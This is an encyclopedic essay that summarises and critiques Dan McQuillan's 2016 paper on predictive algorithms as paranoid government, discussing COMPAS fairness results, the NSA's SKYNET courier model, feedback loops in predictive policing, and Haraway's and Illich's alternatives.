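# Dan McQuillan's "Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative" (2016)

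## Background up to 2016 and the paper's account of how algorithms see

*Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative* (2016) is an article by Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, about what changes when institutions use computers to predict what people will do. It was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Big Data & Society* (catalogues list the date as either 1 October or 1 November 2016). McQuillan argues that government by predictive algorithm tends towards paranoia because it finds patterns in coincidence, acts on them before anything has happened, and learns from the results of its own actions. As an alternative, McQuillan proposes turning the same techniques into "convivial" tools, the social critic Ivan Illich's term for tools that people keep within limits and use for their own purposes.

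According to Bannerman (2025), in *'Resisting AI' with Dan McQuillan*, McQuillan took a doctorate in experimental particle physics, then worked with people with learning disabilities and mental health problems, created websites with asylum seekers, and had spells at Amnesty International and the NHS. His physics background shows in the paper, a good part of which compares how a physicist fits a line to measurements with how a data scientist fits one to data about people.

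### From watching to predicting

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency and its British counterpart GCHQ were collecting communications data in bulk. Much of the debate that followed invoked Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with its screens that watch the viewer, and treated the harm as a loss of privacy. The engineer Steve Mann had proposed countering surveillance with "sousveillance", or watching from below, in which people wear cameras to film the institutions that film them. McQuillan thinks Orwell and Mann both picture surveillance as somebody watching somebody else, with the dispute being over who gets to see whom, and that this picture no longer fits. With data on this scale, hardly anybody looks at the records, and machines process them to produce forecasts.

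McQuillan had started on this a year earlier, in *Algorithmic States of Exception* (2015). That article treats the Snowden affair as partly a diversion, since Silicon Valley's tracking of its own users for advertising reaches as far as the spy programmes do. It borrows the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of a "state of exception", in which a government suspends the law but its actions keep the force of law. People usually discover that they are on the American no-fly list, for example, when they try to board a plane, and they can only find out whether they have come off it by trying again. In Chicago, an algorithm produced a "heat list" of 420 people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a police commander visited them to warn them. At least one worried that the visit would make his neighbours think he was an informer. The 2015 article is mostly about law and resistance and has a few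 paragraphs on how an algorithm produces such a list, which the 2016 paper explains in more detail.

The paper uses satellite photographs as its example. The case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied heavily on them, and critics later blamed Colin Powell and other officials for misusing the pictures but overlooked how the pictures were made. A satellite's sensor produces voltages. Software converts these into digital signals and then into pixel values, corrects the values for light that the atmosphere absorbed and scattered (using other measurements or a model of the air), assembles an image and sends it through error-correcting protocols. Viewers see none of this processing and take the image for a direct view.

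The analogy is imperfect because correcting a picture for haze usually makes it match the ground more closely, and somebody can always go and check. Processing alone therefore doesn't prove distortion. But McQuillan mainly needs the weaker point that people mistake a heavily computed result for a direct view. This applies rather well to a risk score, because when somebody uses the score, the outcome it predicts hasn't happened yet and can't be checked. "The algorithmic eye is not ocular but oracular," McQuillan writes. In this account, it is the eye of a seer, whose predictions call for action to avert misfortune.

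### Fitting a line

Machine learning fits a mathematical function to past examples to predict new cases. McQuillan explains it with house prices. The features, x, are known facts about a house, such as its location and number of rooms, and the target, y, is its price. One assumes that some function f connects them, y = f(x), and the algorithm makes "the least bad guess" at f.

To illustrate the procedure, suppose the past examples are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and that f is a straight line, y = ax + b. The numbers a and b are the parameters, which textbooks write together as θ. The cost, J(θ), is the sum of the squares of the line's vertical distances from the points. The line y = x + 1 passes through (1, 2) and (2, 3) but misses (3, 5) by 1, so its cost is 1. The line y = 1.5x + 0.33 misses the three points by about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.17, so its cost is about 0.17, the lowest of any straight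 line. At x = 4 it predicts 6.33.

With three points, a formula gives that answer outright. With many features, the computer usually finds it by gradient descent, which McQuillan compares to a blind mountaineer descending into a crater one step at a time. If a and b both start at zero, the cost is 38. The slope of J at that point shows which way is down, and a small step in that direction, to a = 0.46 and b = 0.20, reduces the cost to 17. "Learning" here just means repeating such steps until the line settles at a = 1.5 and b = 0.33.

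To classify people instead of predicting house prices, an analyst makes f return a probability and chooses a cost function that pushes the outputs firmly towards yes or no. Statisticians call this logistic regression. The output for a new person is a risk score. Once somebody chooses a cut-off, everyone who scores above it is put in the category, which is "terrorist" in McQuillan's example.

The arithmetic is sound, but McQuillan is bothered by how much of it somebody had to choose, which he calls the "relatively arbitrary character of machine learning". The three points illustrate his complaint. If the misses are added up without being squared, the best line becomes y = 1.5x + 0.5, which predicts 6.5 at x = 4. If curves are allowed, a parabola runs through all three points and predicts 8. The danger here is overfitting, since a function that reproduces its examples perfectly may have captured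 their accidents, and three points are too few to tell whether this one has. The engineer also chooses what goes into x. Physical quantities like mass are connected to a wide body of experiments, while a feature in machine learning has whatever role the engineer gives it. McQuillan calls the construction of features "one of the dark arts of machine learning" and suspects that the outlook of the engineer's employer influences it.

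Statisticians have since made the complaint more precise. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the data is within a small margin of the best model's. Noisy problems such as predicting crime tend to have many models this close in accuracy, and those models can still disagree about a particular person. The two lines above are an example. Their errors, measured by squared misses, are close at 0.17 and 0.25, but if the cut-off for "high risk" is 6.4, a newcomer with x = 4 is high risk under only one of them.

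### From correlation to due process

Fitting a line does not test whether x causes y. If the two columns are swapped, the same procedure produces a best line for x given y. A physicist fits a line hoping to find the mechanism behind it, but on McQuillan's account a data scientist can stop at the line, so correlation replaces causation. This is fine for many purposes, such as filtering spam, that don't require knowing causes. It becomes a problem when someone intervenes in a person's life because of the correlation, since that person may only resemble other people who did something.

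McQuillan then argues that machine learning is opaque. With hundreds of features and millions of examples, nobody can follow how the function gets from input to output. McQuillan takes an example from Jenna Burrell, who had written about opacity in the same journal earlier in 2016. A certain kind of spam filter gives weight to obvious words like "money", but also to "visit" and "will", for no human reason. McQuillan concludes that the operations of machine learning "preclude openness and, by implication, accountability".

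Opacity matters more when the data is skewed, and crime records partly reflect what police and prosecutors did. McQuillan cites research by Rehavi and Starr on US federal cases, in which black arrestees, especially black men, fared moderately worse than white people arrested for the same crimes with the same criminal history. Most of the gap seemed to arise when prosecutors first chose the charges. A function trained on such records will reproduce the pattern, and its opacity will hide this.

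McQuillan argues that people put up with this because the results take on the authority of science. The name "data science" contributes to that authority, as does mathematics imported from other fields. The company PredPol, for example, used earthquake models to forecast petty crime. When critics charged that the Chicago heat list discriminated against black residents, police officials pointed to the mathematical nature of the analysis, as McQuillan had noted in 2015.

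The chain ends with due process, the principle that the state must give its reasons and hear the other side before it takes something away from a person. McQuillan traces it to Clause 39 of Magna Carta. Kerr and Earle had already made the legal argument in *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption* (2013). They are concerned with preemptive predictions, which are used deliberately to narrow another person's future options, and they warn that prediction may come to replace proof. A forecast is much harder for an accused person to answer than evidence about what they did, especially if nobody will explain it. Kerr and Earle therefore want people to be able to examine and contest predictions about themselves.

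In 2015, McQuillan had already made a far stronger claim than Kerr and Earle, arguing that predictive algorithms make due process impossible in principle because they obscure the act of inference itself. His argument depends entirely on this premise about opacity.

### The COMPAS dispute

The paper's evidence that bias already travels through such systems includes a one-sentence reference to COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. An analysis had shown, McQuillan writes, that it discriminates against black defendants. The analysis is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters at that news organisation obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was back under arrest within two years. For 7,214 defendants they set the outcome against the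 score, counting "medium" and "high" (5 to 10 on a ten-point scale) as higher risk. These are the counts for black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, yet scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended, yet scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Scored higher risk and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |
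| Reoffended, out of the whole group | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, an error known as a false positive. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was fair because about six in ten of the people labelled higher-risk did reoffend in both groups. Both sides' calculations were correct, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes.

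Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why no score could have satisfied everybody. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is an arithmetic identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. If black and white defendants have the same PPV and FNR, both taken from the whole Broward sample, and only their base rates differ, the formula still gives false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent respectively. So if the label must have the same PPV for both groups, most of the gap that ProPublica found comes with the unequal base rates.

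Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that express probabilities. They required calibration, meaning that in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent do reoffend. They also required that people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same hold for people who don't. All three conditions can be met at once only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof appeared in September 2016, a month after the journal had accepted McQuillan's paper. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) later proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, though approximate fairness remains possible.

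McQuillan's sentence about COMPAS is therefore hasty. The score discriminates by one defensible measure but not by another, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a system of human decision-makers would face the same conflict, so the problem is not specific to algorithms. But the proofs take the base rates as given, and McQuillan is suspicious of where those rates come from. "Reoffending" in these data means a new arrest. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, then the 51 per cent measures policing as well as conduct, and a score that accurately reflects that figure reflects both. The legal and statistical study *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses causal methods to separate bias in the COMPAS dataset from bias that the model adds. It finds that the data contain racial bias and that regression models amplify it. This supports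 McQuillan's underlying point better than the error rates he cites.

### Whether anyone can see inside

COMPAS is a poor example of the opacity that McQuillan describes. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe declined to share its calculations, saying they were proprietary, though it disclosed that the formula, which draws on 137 questions, includes factors such as education and employment. A legislature could end that kind of opacity with a statute. McQuillan mentions commercial secrecy but conflates it with a different problem, in which the whole function is open to inspection and still no one can understand it.

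Scoring people requires such an opaque function less often than McQuillan's paper implies. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes how Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, kept making the models more complicated and saw no gain in performance. On a dataset for which a colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 connection weights, models that a person could read did as well as the black boxes or slightly better, perhaps because their makers could spot the mistakes in them. Experiments on newer credit data have had the same result. The opacity of a questionnaire-based score like COMPAS therefore seems more a choice than a necessity.

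Large neural networks are a harder case, and McQuillan's "We simply can't see how it works" is now half true of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm inside a trained network by examining its internal signals and altering them to see what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) singles out two successes in language models: the discovery of a mechanism that continues a pattern from earlier in the text, and of a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Both involve small, well-defined tasks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and judge that current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to scale to the most advanced models. They also warn that researchers often study a simpler model that imitates the network, and that this model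 can produce the same output in a different way. A mechanism missing from the simpler model may therefore still operate in the original.

Less demanding tools, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, estimate after a decision how much each feature contributed to it. A defendant should be wary of them because someone can rig a model of reoffending so that neither tool reveals its unfairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the 2020 experiment in which Slack and colleagues showed this.

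The mathematics rules out openness in fewer cases than McQuillan supposed, so the due-process argument applies to fewer cases too. Where a readable model predicts as well as an unreadable one, a court can insist on the readable one, and an institution could then meet Kerr and Earle's demand. Nobody can yet meet it in full for decisions that rely on a large neural network. Even the partial methods need access to the model's internals, which the company has but the person with the score usually does not.

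## Why the paper calls predictive government paranoid

McQuillan argues that opacity and bias, which can spoil a single decision, could also send a whole system of government wrong. He draws on *Seeing Like a State*, in which the scholar James C. Scott asks why so many grand schemes to improve people's lives have ended in disaster. Scott's cases include the Great Leap Forward in China, collectivised farming in Russia, compulsory villages in Tanzania, and new cities such as Brasília. Officials can't easily tax, conscript or control people whose way of life they don't understand. In Scott's account, the modern state therefore forces messy local practices into simple forms that its officials can read. He calls this making society legible.

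### Scott's four conditions and a fifth

The disasters Scott describes combine four conditions. Officials impose a simple order on nature and society, and they hold a "high-modernist" ideology, a confidence in rational design that draws its authority from science. The state is authoritarian, and civil society is too weak to stop it. McQuillan argues that government by algorithm meets all four.

High modernism fits best, since data science relies on the authority of science. The ordering of society fits less well, because Scott's planners changed how people lived to make them legible, for instance by moving them into planned villages. A model instead uses data about people's lives as they are and simplifies at the end, when it reduces hundreds of features to one score.

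The other two conditions fit poorly. By "authoritarian" McQuillan means that algorithmic decisions escape democratic oversight, but many routine administrative processes do too, and Scott had in mind states that could uproot millions of people. McQuillan considers civil society weak because nobody has yet described the effects of algorithms in terms that its usual organisations can act on. Yet the paper relies on leaked documents that journalists published, on ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, and on researchers who were already testing algorithms for bias. McQuillan does hedge, writing that algorithmic governance unites the four conditions "in some sense".

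McQuillan adds a fifth condition, paranoia, which comes from the intelligence agencies. Their job leads them to see threats everywhere, and they adopted big data early. As other parts of government take up the same methods, he expects "seeing like a state" to become "seeing like a secret state". His main example is an NSA programme called SKYNET.

### SKYNET

The slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) are dated 5 June 2012 and describe a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. NSA analysts had records for about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. (McQuillan writes of 55 million people, but one person can have several phones.) The records included times, durations, contacts and locations, but not what anyone said. The analysts computed 80 features from these records, and they knew of seven phones that belonged to couriers.

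The analysts first averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average. To catch half of the couriers this way, they had to wrongly flag 20 per cent of ordinary phones. They then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each built from a slightly different random selection of the data and questions. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions (McQuillan's example is whether someone is under 24). Each answer leads to another question or to a final label. With the random forest, the analysts could still catch half of the couriers while wrongly flagging only 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones.

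McQuillan describes the test as training on six couriers and looking for the seventh. The analysts actually repeated this seven times, leaving out a different courier each time, which is a sensible way to use scarce data. But with only seven test cases, missing one more or one fewer courier would change the miss rate by 14 percentage points.

The analysts got more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and taking phone numbers from them. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent. But the analysts had kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they had chosen the new examples partly for moving the way couriers were supposed to.

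These rates sound tiny, but almost everybody in the data is innocent:

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400

How bad this is depends on the base rate, the share of phones that belong to couriers. Suppose 100 phones do, and the model flags 50 of them. At the higher false-positive rate, about one flagged phone in 2,000 belongs to a courier, and at the lower rate about one in 89. If 1,000 phones belong to couriers, the lower rate gives about one in ten. With only 100 couriers' phones, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers.

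The lower rate is also imprecise, because it is based on so few false positives. Tables in the ACLU's *SKYNET* copy of the slides show that the analysts measured false positives on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, so 0.008 per cent means eight phones. The count could easily have been four or fifteen by chance, which would put the total for Pakistan anywhere from 2,200 to 8,250.

Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued in Ars Technica in February 2016 that the NSA's model would perform far worse than the agency estimated. According to McQuillan, they objected that there were very few known couriers compared with the population, that random forests tend to overfit, and that the slides lacked proper measures of quality. One of their experts, Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians, said the assessment was worthless if the analysts had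 tested the model on the same records they used to train it, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* The analysts held back each courier they tested from the training data. But they also trained the model on 100,000 random phones, and it is unclear from the slides whether they counted false positives on those same phones. If they did, Ball's objection applies and the real false-positive rates are higher.

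The Ars Technica headline went further and suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* quotes a more cautious expert, Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise, who thought the algorithm probably advised human analysts, who made the final decisions. Ball also told the magazine that random forests are a good method, and blamed the training data and the validation. Popular Science adds that US drone strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, so the government can hardly have treated all 99,000 false positives as targets.

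Nothing in the slides indicates that anyone acted on a list of 99,000 phones, or of 4,400. The analysts ranked the phones by score and looked at the top 500, which included 21 that the agency had already "tasked", or singled out for surveillance. Random selection would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It does suggest that the model had found something, though part of that may have been the agency's earlier suspicions. A second presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents includes a stage of "analytic triage", which fits Treinen's guess.

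The phone with the top score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Zaidan's job involved travelling to meet militants, and the analysts noted on the slide that he worked for Al Jazeera. He later sued the US government, believing that he was on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim, partly because he had not alleged that a drone strike had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. Such lists are secret, so it is hard to see how he could have known whether one had.

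Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said in 2014 that "We kill people based on metadata", and Gizmodo's *The NSA Actually Named a Program SKYNET* quotes The Intercept's finding that analysts often identify drone targets partly from metadata. McQuillan acknowledges that SKYNET's own contribution is unknown. The case is good evidence that the NSA was ready to infer suspicion from very few examples, but it only weakly supports the claim that a machine was choosing whom to kill.

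### Threat, coincidence and feedback

McQuillan uses the idea of "apperception" to connect SKYNET to paranoia. The philosopher Leibniz used this word for small, unconscious perceptions coming into consciousness, and psychologists later used it for the way people fit a new experience into the whole of their past experience. For an algorithm, training data plays the role of past experience. Institutions turn to prediction where they fear something, such as a bad debt, a crime or an attack, and threat and anxiety also drive paranoid thinking.

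"Paranoid" describes the institution more than the algorithm, since a random forest can sort films as well as suspects. SKYNET isn't a very good example of this paranoia, because a paranoid agency would presumably flag everybody rather than miss a courier, and these analysts accepted missing half of the couriers to keep false positives down.

McQuillan next argues that a paranoid person sees intention in coincidence, and that machine learning is similarly "based on finding meaning in patterns of coincidence". Seeing connections between unrelated things is called apophenia. This goes too far as a description of all machine learning. If a pattern keeps predicting cases outside the model's training data, it is not a coincidence, even if nobody can explain it, and engineers test models on such cases to weed out coincidental patterns. The criticism is fair when the tests are weak, as in the test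 with seven couriers.

McQuillan's argument rests mainly on feedback between predictions and behaviour. The sociologist Adrian Mackenzie had pointed out that a model relies on stable categories, yet acting on its predictions may change how people behave, in ways absent from its training data. Mackenzie thought this might thwart prediction, but McQuillan worries that it will make predictions confirm themselves. Preemption, in the philosopher Brian Massumi's phrase, "brings the future into the present", and the next model is then trained on data from a world that the last one helped to shape. Similarly, a paranoid person who treats the neighbours as enemies may make them hostile.

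### Feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing is a good place to test this, because the loop is easy to describe. The software forecasts where crime will happen, officers go there and record what they find, and their records go back into the software. In Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, PredPol's forecast for a place r at time t is

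λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the place's background rate, and the sum runs over its earlier incidents, at times t_i. Each incident raises the forecast by θω, and the rise then fades, faster if ω is larger. A burglary that a resident reported and an offence that a patrol happened to notice enter the formula in the same way.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran this algorithm on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. Lum's HRDAG summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, where police had already recorded most of the drug crime. Health surveys combined with census data suggested that drug use was far more widespread.

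Lum and Isaac's simulation used drug crime, which PredPol does not forecast, and people don't always take drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that the researchers chose drugs because surveys offer a measure independent of the police. It adds that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The loop also appears in the simulation even if the survey estimates are wrong, as long as officers find extra crime where the software sends them. However, Lum and Isaac did not study actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes.

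Ensign and colleagues proved that such a loop can send police to areas out of proportion to their crime rates. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to A can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal. The odds of each outcome depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. When the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the officer eventually visits B practically every time.

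However, the theorem concerns the very long run. If chance is ignored and each colour starts with one ball, A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power 10/11. After a million recorded crimes in B, A would still get more than a fifth of the visits. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the power is 1/2 and the loop skews visits much sooner. After 10,000 recorded crimes in B, A gets about 1 per cent of visits when it should get a third. PredPol may concentrate visits faster than the urn because it sends officers to the places with the highest forecasts instead of drawing lots.

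The model changes a good deal once residents also report crimes. Let s be A's true share of crime, and let w_r and w_d be the weights of reported and discovered crimes in the data. If r and d are the rates at which residents report crimes and officers discover them, A's eventual share of visits is

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κs], where κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / [w_d(d_B − d_A)]

Putting numbers into the formula, and assuming that reports and discoveries both match the true crime rates, gives these shares for the quieter area:

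| Crime rates in A and B | A's true share | A's visits, reports half the weight | A's visits, reports a tenth of the weight | A's visits, no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 46.4% | 37.6% | 0% |
| 10% and 20% | 33.3% | 26.8% | 8.9% | 0% |

So the loop is severe when police supply nearly all of the data, and it becomes mild once residents supply much of it. This makes it a much bigger problem for drug crime, which patrols mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which residents often report. Residents' reports can also be skewed because, as HRDAG points out, some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than others. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. It keeps crime rates fixed, but a patrol that prevents crime would leave fewer incidents to record and so lower the forecast.

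*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, analyzes data from a field experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice was random, and the officers didn't know which had drawn the map. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but more crime happened in those boxes, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

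Two of these three researchers co-founded PredPol, but the experiment's design is the bigger limitation. They compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had the same biases. Each division also switched between the two at random from day to day, so any distortion the algorithm introduced into the crime records could have reached the analysts' maps too. The experiment is decent evidence that the software did not make arrests more skewed from one day to the next, but it could not have detected the kind of slow feedback loop McQuillan has in mind. The urn model would predict only a weak loop here, because the targets were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from the public.

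McQuillan's claim about feedback therefore holds only where an institution gathers most of its own evidence and looks mainly in the places its last prediction identified. Even then, the damage can be repaired. Ensign and colleagues also show how to change the data fed into such a system so that it learns the true crime rates. This is hard to reconcile with McQuillan's view that regulating particular uses of pattern-finding is like trying to hold back the tide.

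### Inceptionism and *The Trial*

To illustrate where this might lead, McQuillan uses images that Google engineers produced in 2015. A deep neural network passes a picture through many layers of simple units, with early layers responding to edges and corners and later ones to things like faces or cars. To see what each layer had picked up, the engineers repeatedly fed what it had partly detected back in as input, so that a faint resemblance grew into a full figure. They called the method "inceptionism", and it produced faces within faces, dog-pigs and fish-camels. McQuillan sees apophenia in these pictures, and warns that the same process applied to society would produce "computational conspiracy theories".

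The engineers had to build that loop on purpose to get such striking images. A network that classifies pictures normally takes one in, gives an answer and stops. McQuillan blurs this by claiming that recursion is the basis of deep learning. Training does send a signal backwards through the network, but in the method the paper describes, that signal measures how far the output is from the desired answer. Training therefore adjusts the network to fit outside examples, whereas inceptionism changes a picture to strengthen patterns the network already faintly detects in it. The images can illustrate the argument, but only the loop through society, with its officers, records and retrained models, could provide evidence for it.

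McQuillan uses Kafka's *The Trial* to describe how predictive government affects the people it targets. Joseph K. is arrested one morning and never learns why, which resembles being given an unexplained risk score, but McQuillan is more interested in how K. reacts. The case takes over K.'s dealings with other people and his sense of his own standing, and he does much of the harm to himself. McQuillan asks what would happen to ordinary relations if people repeatedly faced baseless interventions that carried the authority of calculation. A small real example is the man in Chicago who feared that a police visit would make him look like an informer. One novel and one anecdote can't establish how people in general would respond, and McQuillan puts the point mostly as a question.

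### Whether "paranoia" is the right word

"Biased feedback" is a plainer name for what happens in Oakland and in the urn. It explains both without psychology, and an engineer can use it to see what to fix. Aradau and Blanke (2017) offer another alternative in *Governing others*, where they argue that security agencies now use algorithms to produce the suspect as an "anomaly" rather than as an enemy. That term is less emotional, and it leaves out the fear that makes an agency look for suspects.

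The word "paranoia" covers a problem that "biased feedback" leaves out, which is treating apparent evasion as evidence. The second SKYNET presentation lists suspicious behaviours that include frequently switching a phone off, swapping SIM cards or handsets too often, and using a phone rarely and only for incoming calls. McQuillan notes that the NSA read switching off and swapping SIM cards as attempts to evade surveillance. Somebody with a bad battery or a cheap second SIM does the same things. A lack of data then becomes grounds for suspicion, and an innocent person has very little to offer in reply. This would happen the first time anyone ran the model, without any feedback.

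But analysts chose the features on that list. They could have left out SIM-swapping, or waited until they had more than seven couriers to train the algorithm on. If anything here is paranoid, it is the agency, and calling the algorithm paranoid makes it too easy to forget the analysts' choices.

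## The alternative the paper takes from Ivan Illich

McQuillan doubts that making agencies count their mistakes and restricting what they may do with a forecast would be enough to stop them acting on weak predictions. He thinks the commitment to prediction "runs too deep", because it draws on science, computing and a society that already values whatever it can calculate. SKYNET partly supports his view, since the NSA's analysts counted their false positives and carried on.

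Illich makes a better argument for the same conclusion in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), though McQuillan doesn't use it. When drivers discover that cars are unsafe, they organise to get safer cars and wider roads. If they succeed, society depends more on cars, and life gets worse for anyone who would rather walk. Similarly, a risk score that made fewer mistakes would be easier to extend from bail to sentencing, and then perhaps to housing.

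This counts against rules that make prediction more accurate or more even-handed, but not against rules that forbid prediction for some purpose. McQuillan's dismissal of regulation is therefore too broad. It also conflicts with Illich, the thinker he relies on most, who wanted constitutional limits on tools.

McQuillan's alternative is first to deflate the scientific authority of predictions and then to use machine learning for convivial purposes.

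### Haraway and the view from nowhere

The first step comes from Donna Haraway, a feminist historian of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) tries to avoid choosing between two views. One is that every claim to knowledge is a move in a struggle for power. Feminists can use this view to attack hostile science, but it leaves them unable to say that their own account of the world is any truer. The other, which she calls feminist critical empiricism, is that feminists should produce better accounts of a real world. Haraway wants to admit that all knowledge has a history and still insist on getting the world right.

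Haraway criticises "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples is a National Geographic Society anniversary volume that printed colour "snapshots" of the outer planets, reassembled from digital signals, as if the reader were looking straight at them. McQuillan makes the same point with satellite photographs. Every view comes from some position, through particular instruments, and misses things. Haraway concludes that only a partial perspective can be objective, because other people can then ask who is looking, from where and what for, and hold that person to account.

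Donna Haraway also rejects relativism. She argues that treating all viewpoints as equally good is a second "god trick", because someone who claims to be everywhere is no more answerable than someone who claims to be nowhere. She prefers the viewpoints of people with little power, who are more likely to notice what the official picture leaves out, but she warns against romanticising them and says their views need critical examination too.

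McQuillan calls all this "feminist empiricism", which is close to Haraway's name for one of the two views she was trying to get beyond. The label is loose, but he keeps the important point that one can attack the authority of science without giving up on facts.

McQuillan doesn't explain what a data scientist would do differently as a result, but Haraway's questions suggest some changes. The makers of COMPAS, for example, would accurately name its prediction "the chance that police will arrest this person again within two years". They would also state whose records they had used and where nobody had tested the score. A named official would be accountable for the cut-off.

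People would also judge the score differently. COMPAS could not have satisfied every measure of fairness at once, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most. A defendant, a crime victim and a judge might reasonably disagree, and nobody can settle the question from a neutral position. On Haraway's view, anyone who offers a measure of fairness should say whose interests it protects, and it would be natural to let the people being scored help choose it.

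Haraway also wants researchers to treat the people they study as agents rather than passive objects. For example, a phone's owner could explain why the phone kept switching off, which the NSA could not work out from its call records.

None of this would stop an agency that is candid about its standpoint. The NSA could admit that it looks for couriers on behalf of the United States, based on seven examples, and still act on the results. Accountability requires somebody with the power to stop the agency, and Haraway's essay is about knowledge. McQuillan turns to Illich to address power over tools.

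### Illich on tools and their limits

Illich's book grew out of seminars at CIDOC, a research centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, and followed his attack on compulsory schooling in *Deschooling Society*. He uses "tool" for anything people design as a means to an end. Drills and power stations are tools, and so are marriage laws, school curricula and systems that produce "health" or "decisions". In this sense, a predictive system includes the fitted function, the database, the cut-off and the officer who knocks on the door. Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* points out that the word "tool" has a tactical advantage, because people can imagine retooling a bit at a time, while "technology" sounds inevitable.

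Illich thinks that institutions pass two watersheds as they grow. At first, an institution solves a clearly stated problem and measures its success. Later, a professional elite uses that success to justify reorganising society around a goal that the elite defines. His main example is medicine, which passed the first watershed around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. Clean water, aspirin and quinine did measurable good, and many of the best remedies were simple. By about 1955 medicine had passed the second watershed. It was producing drug-resistant microbes and other new illnesses, spending heavily on prolonging the lives of the very sick, and treating care by relatives as second-rate.

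A spam filter has not crossed the second watershed, because it solves a clear problem and its users can see whether it works. A risk score would cross it if the vendor's accuracy figures became the reason to score more people for more purposes, and the vendor decided what "risk" means.

Illich concedes that nobody can add up harms such as loneliness, illusion and social control on a common scale, so we can't tell by measurement alone when the second watershed has been crossed. Medicine is also a weaker example than he thought, because people in most countries now live much longer than they did in 1955. His political judgement could be poor too. Even after the Great Leap Forward, he thought Mao's China might have the only existing government able to rebuild society along convivial lines.

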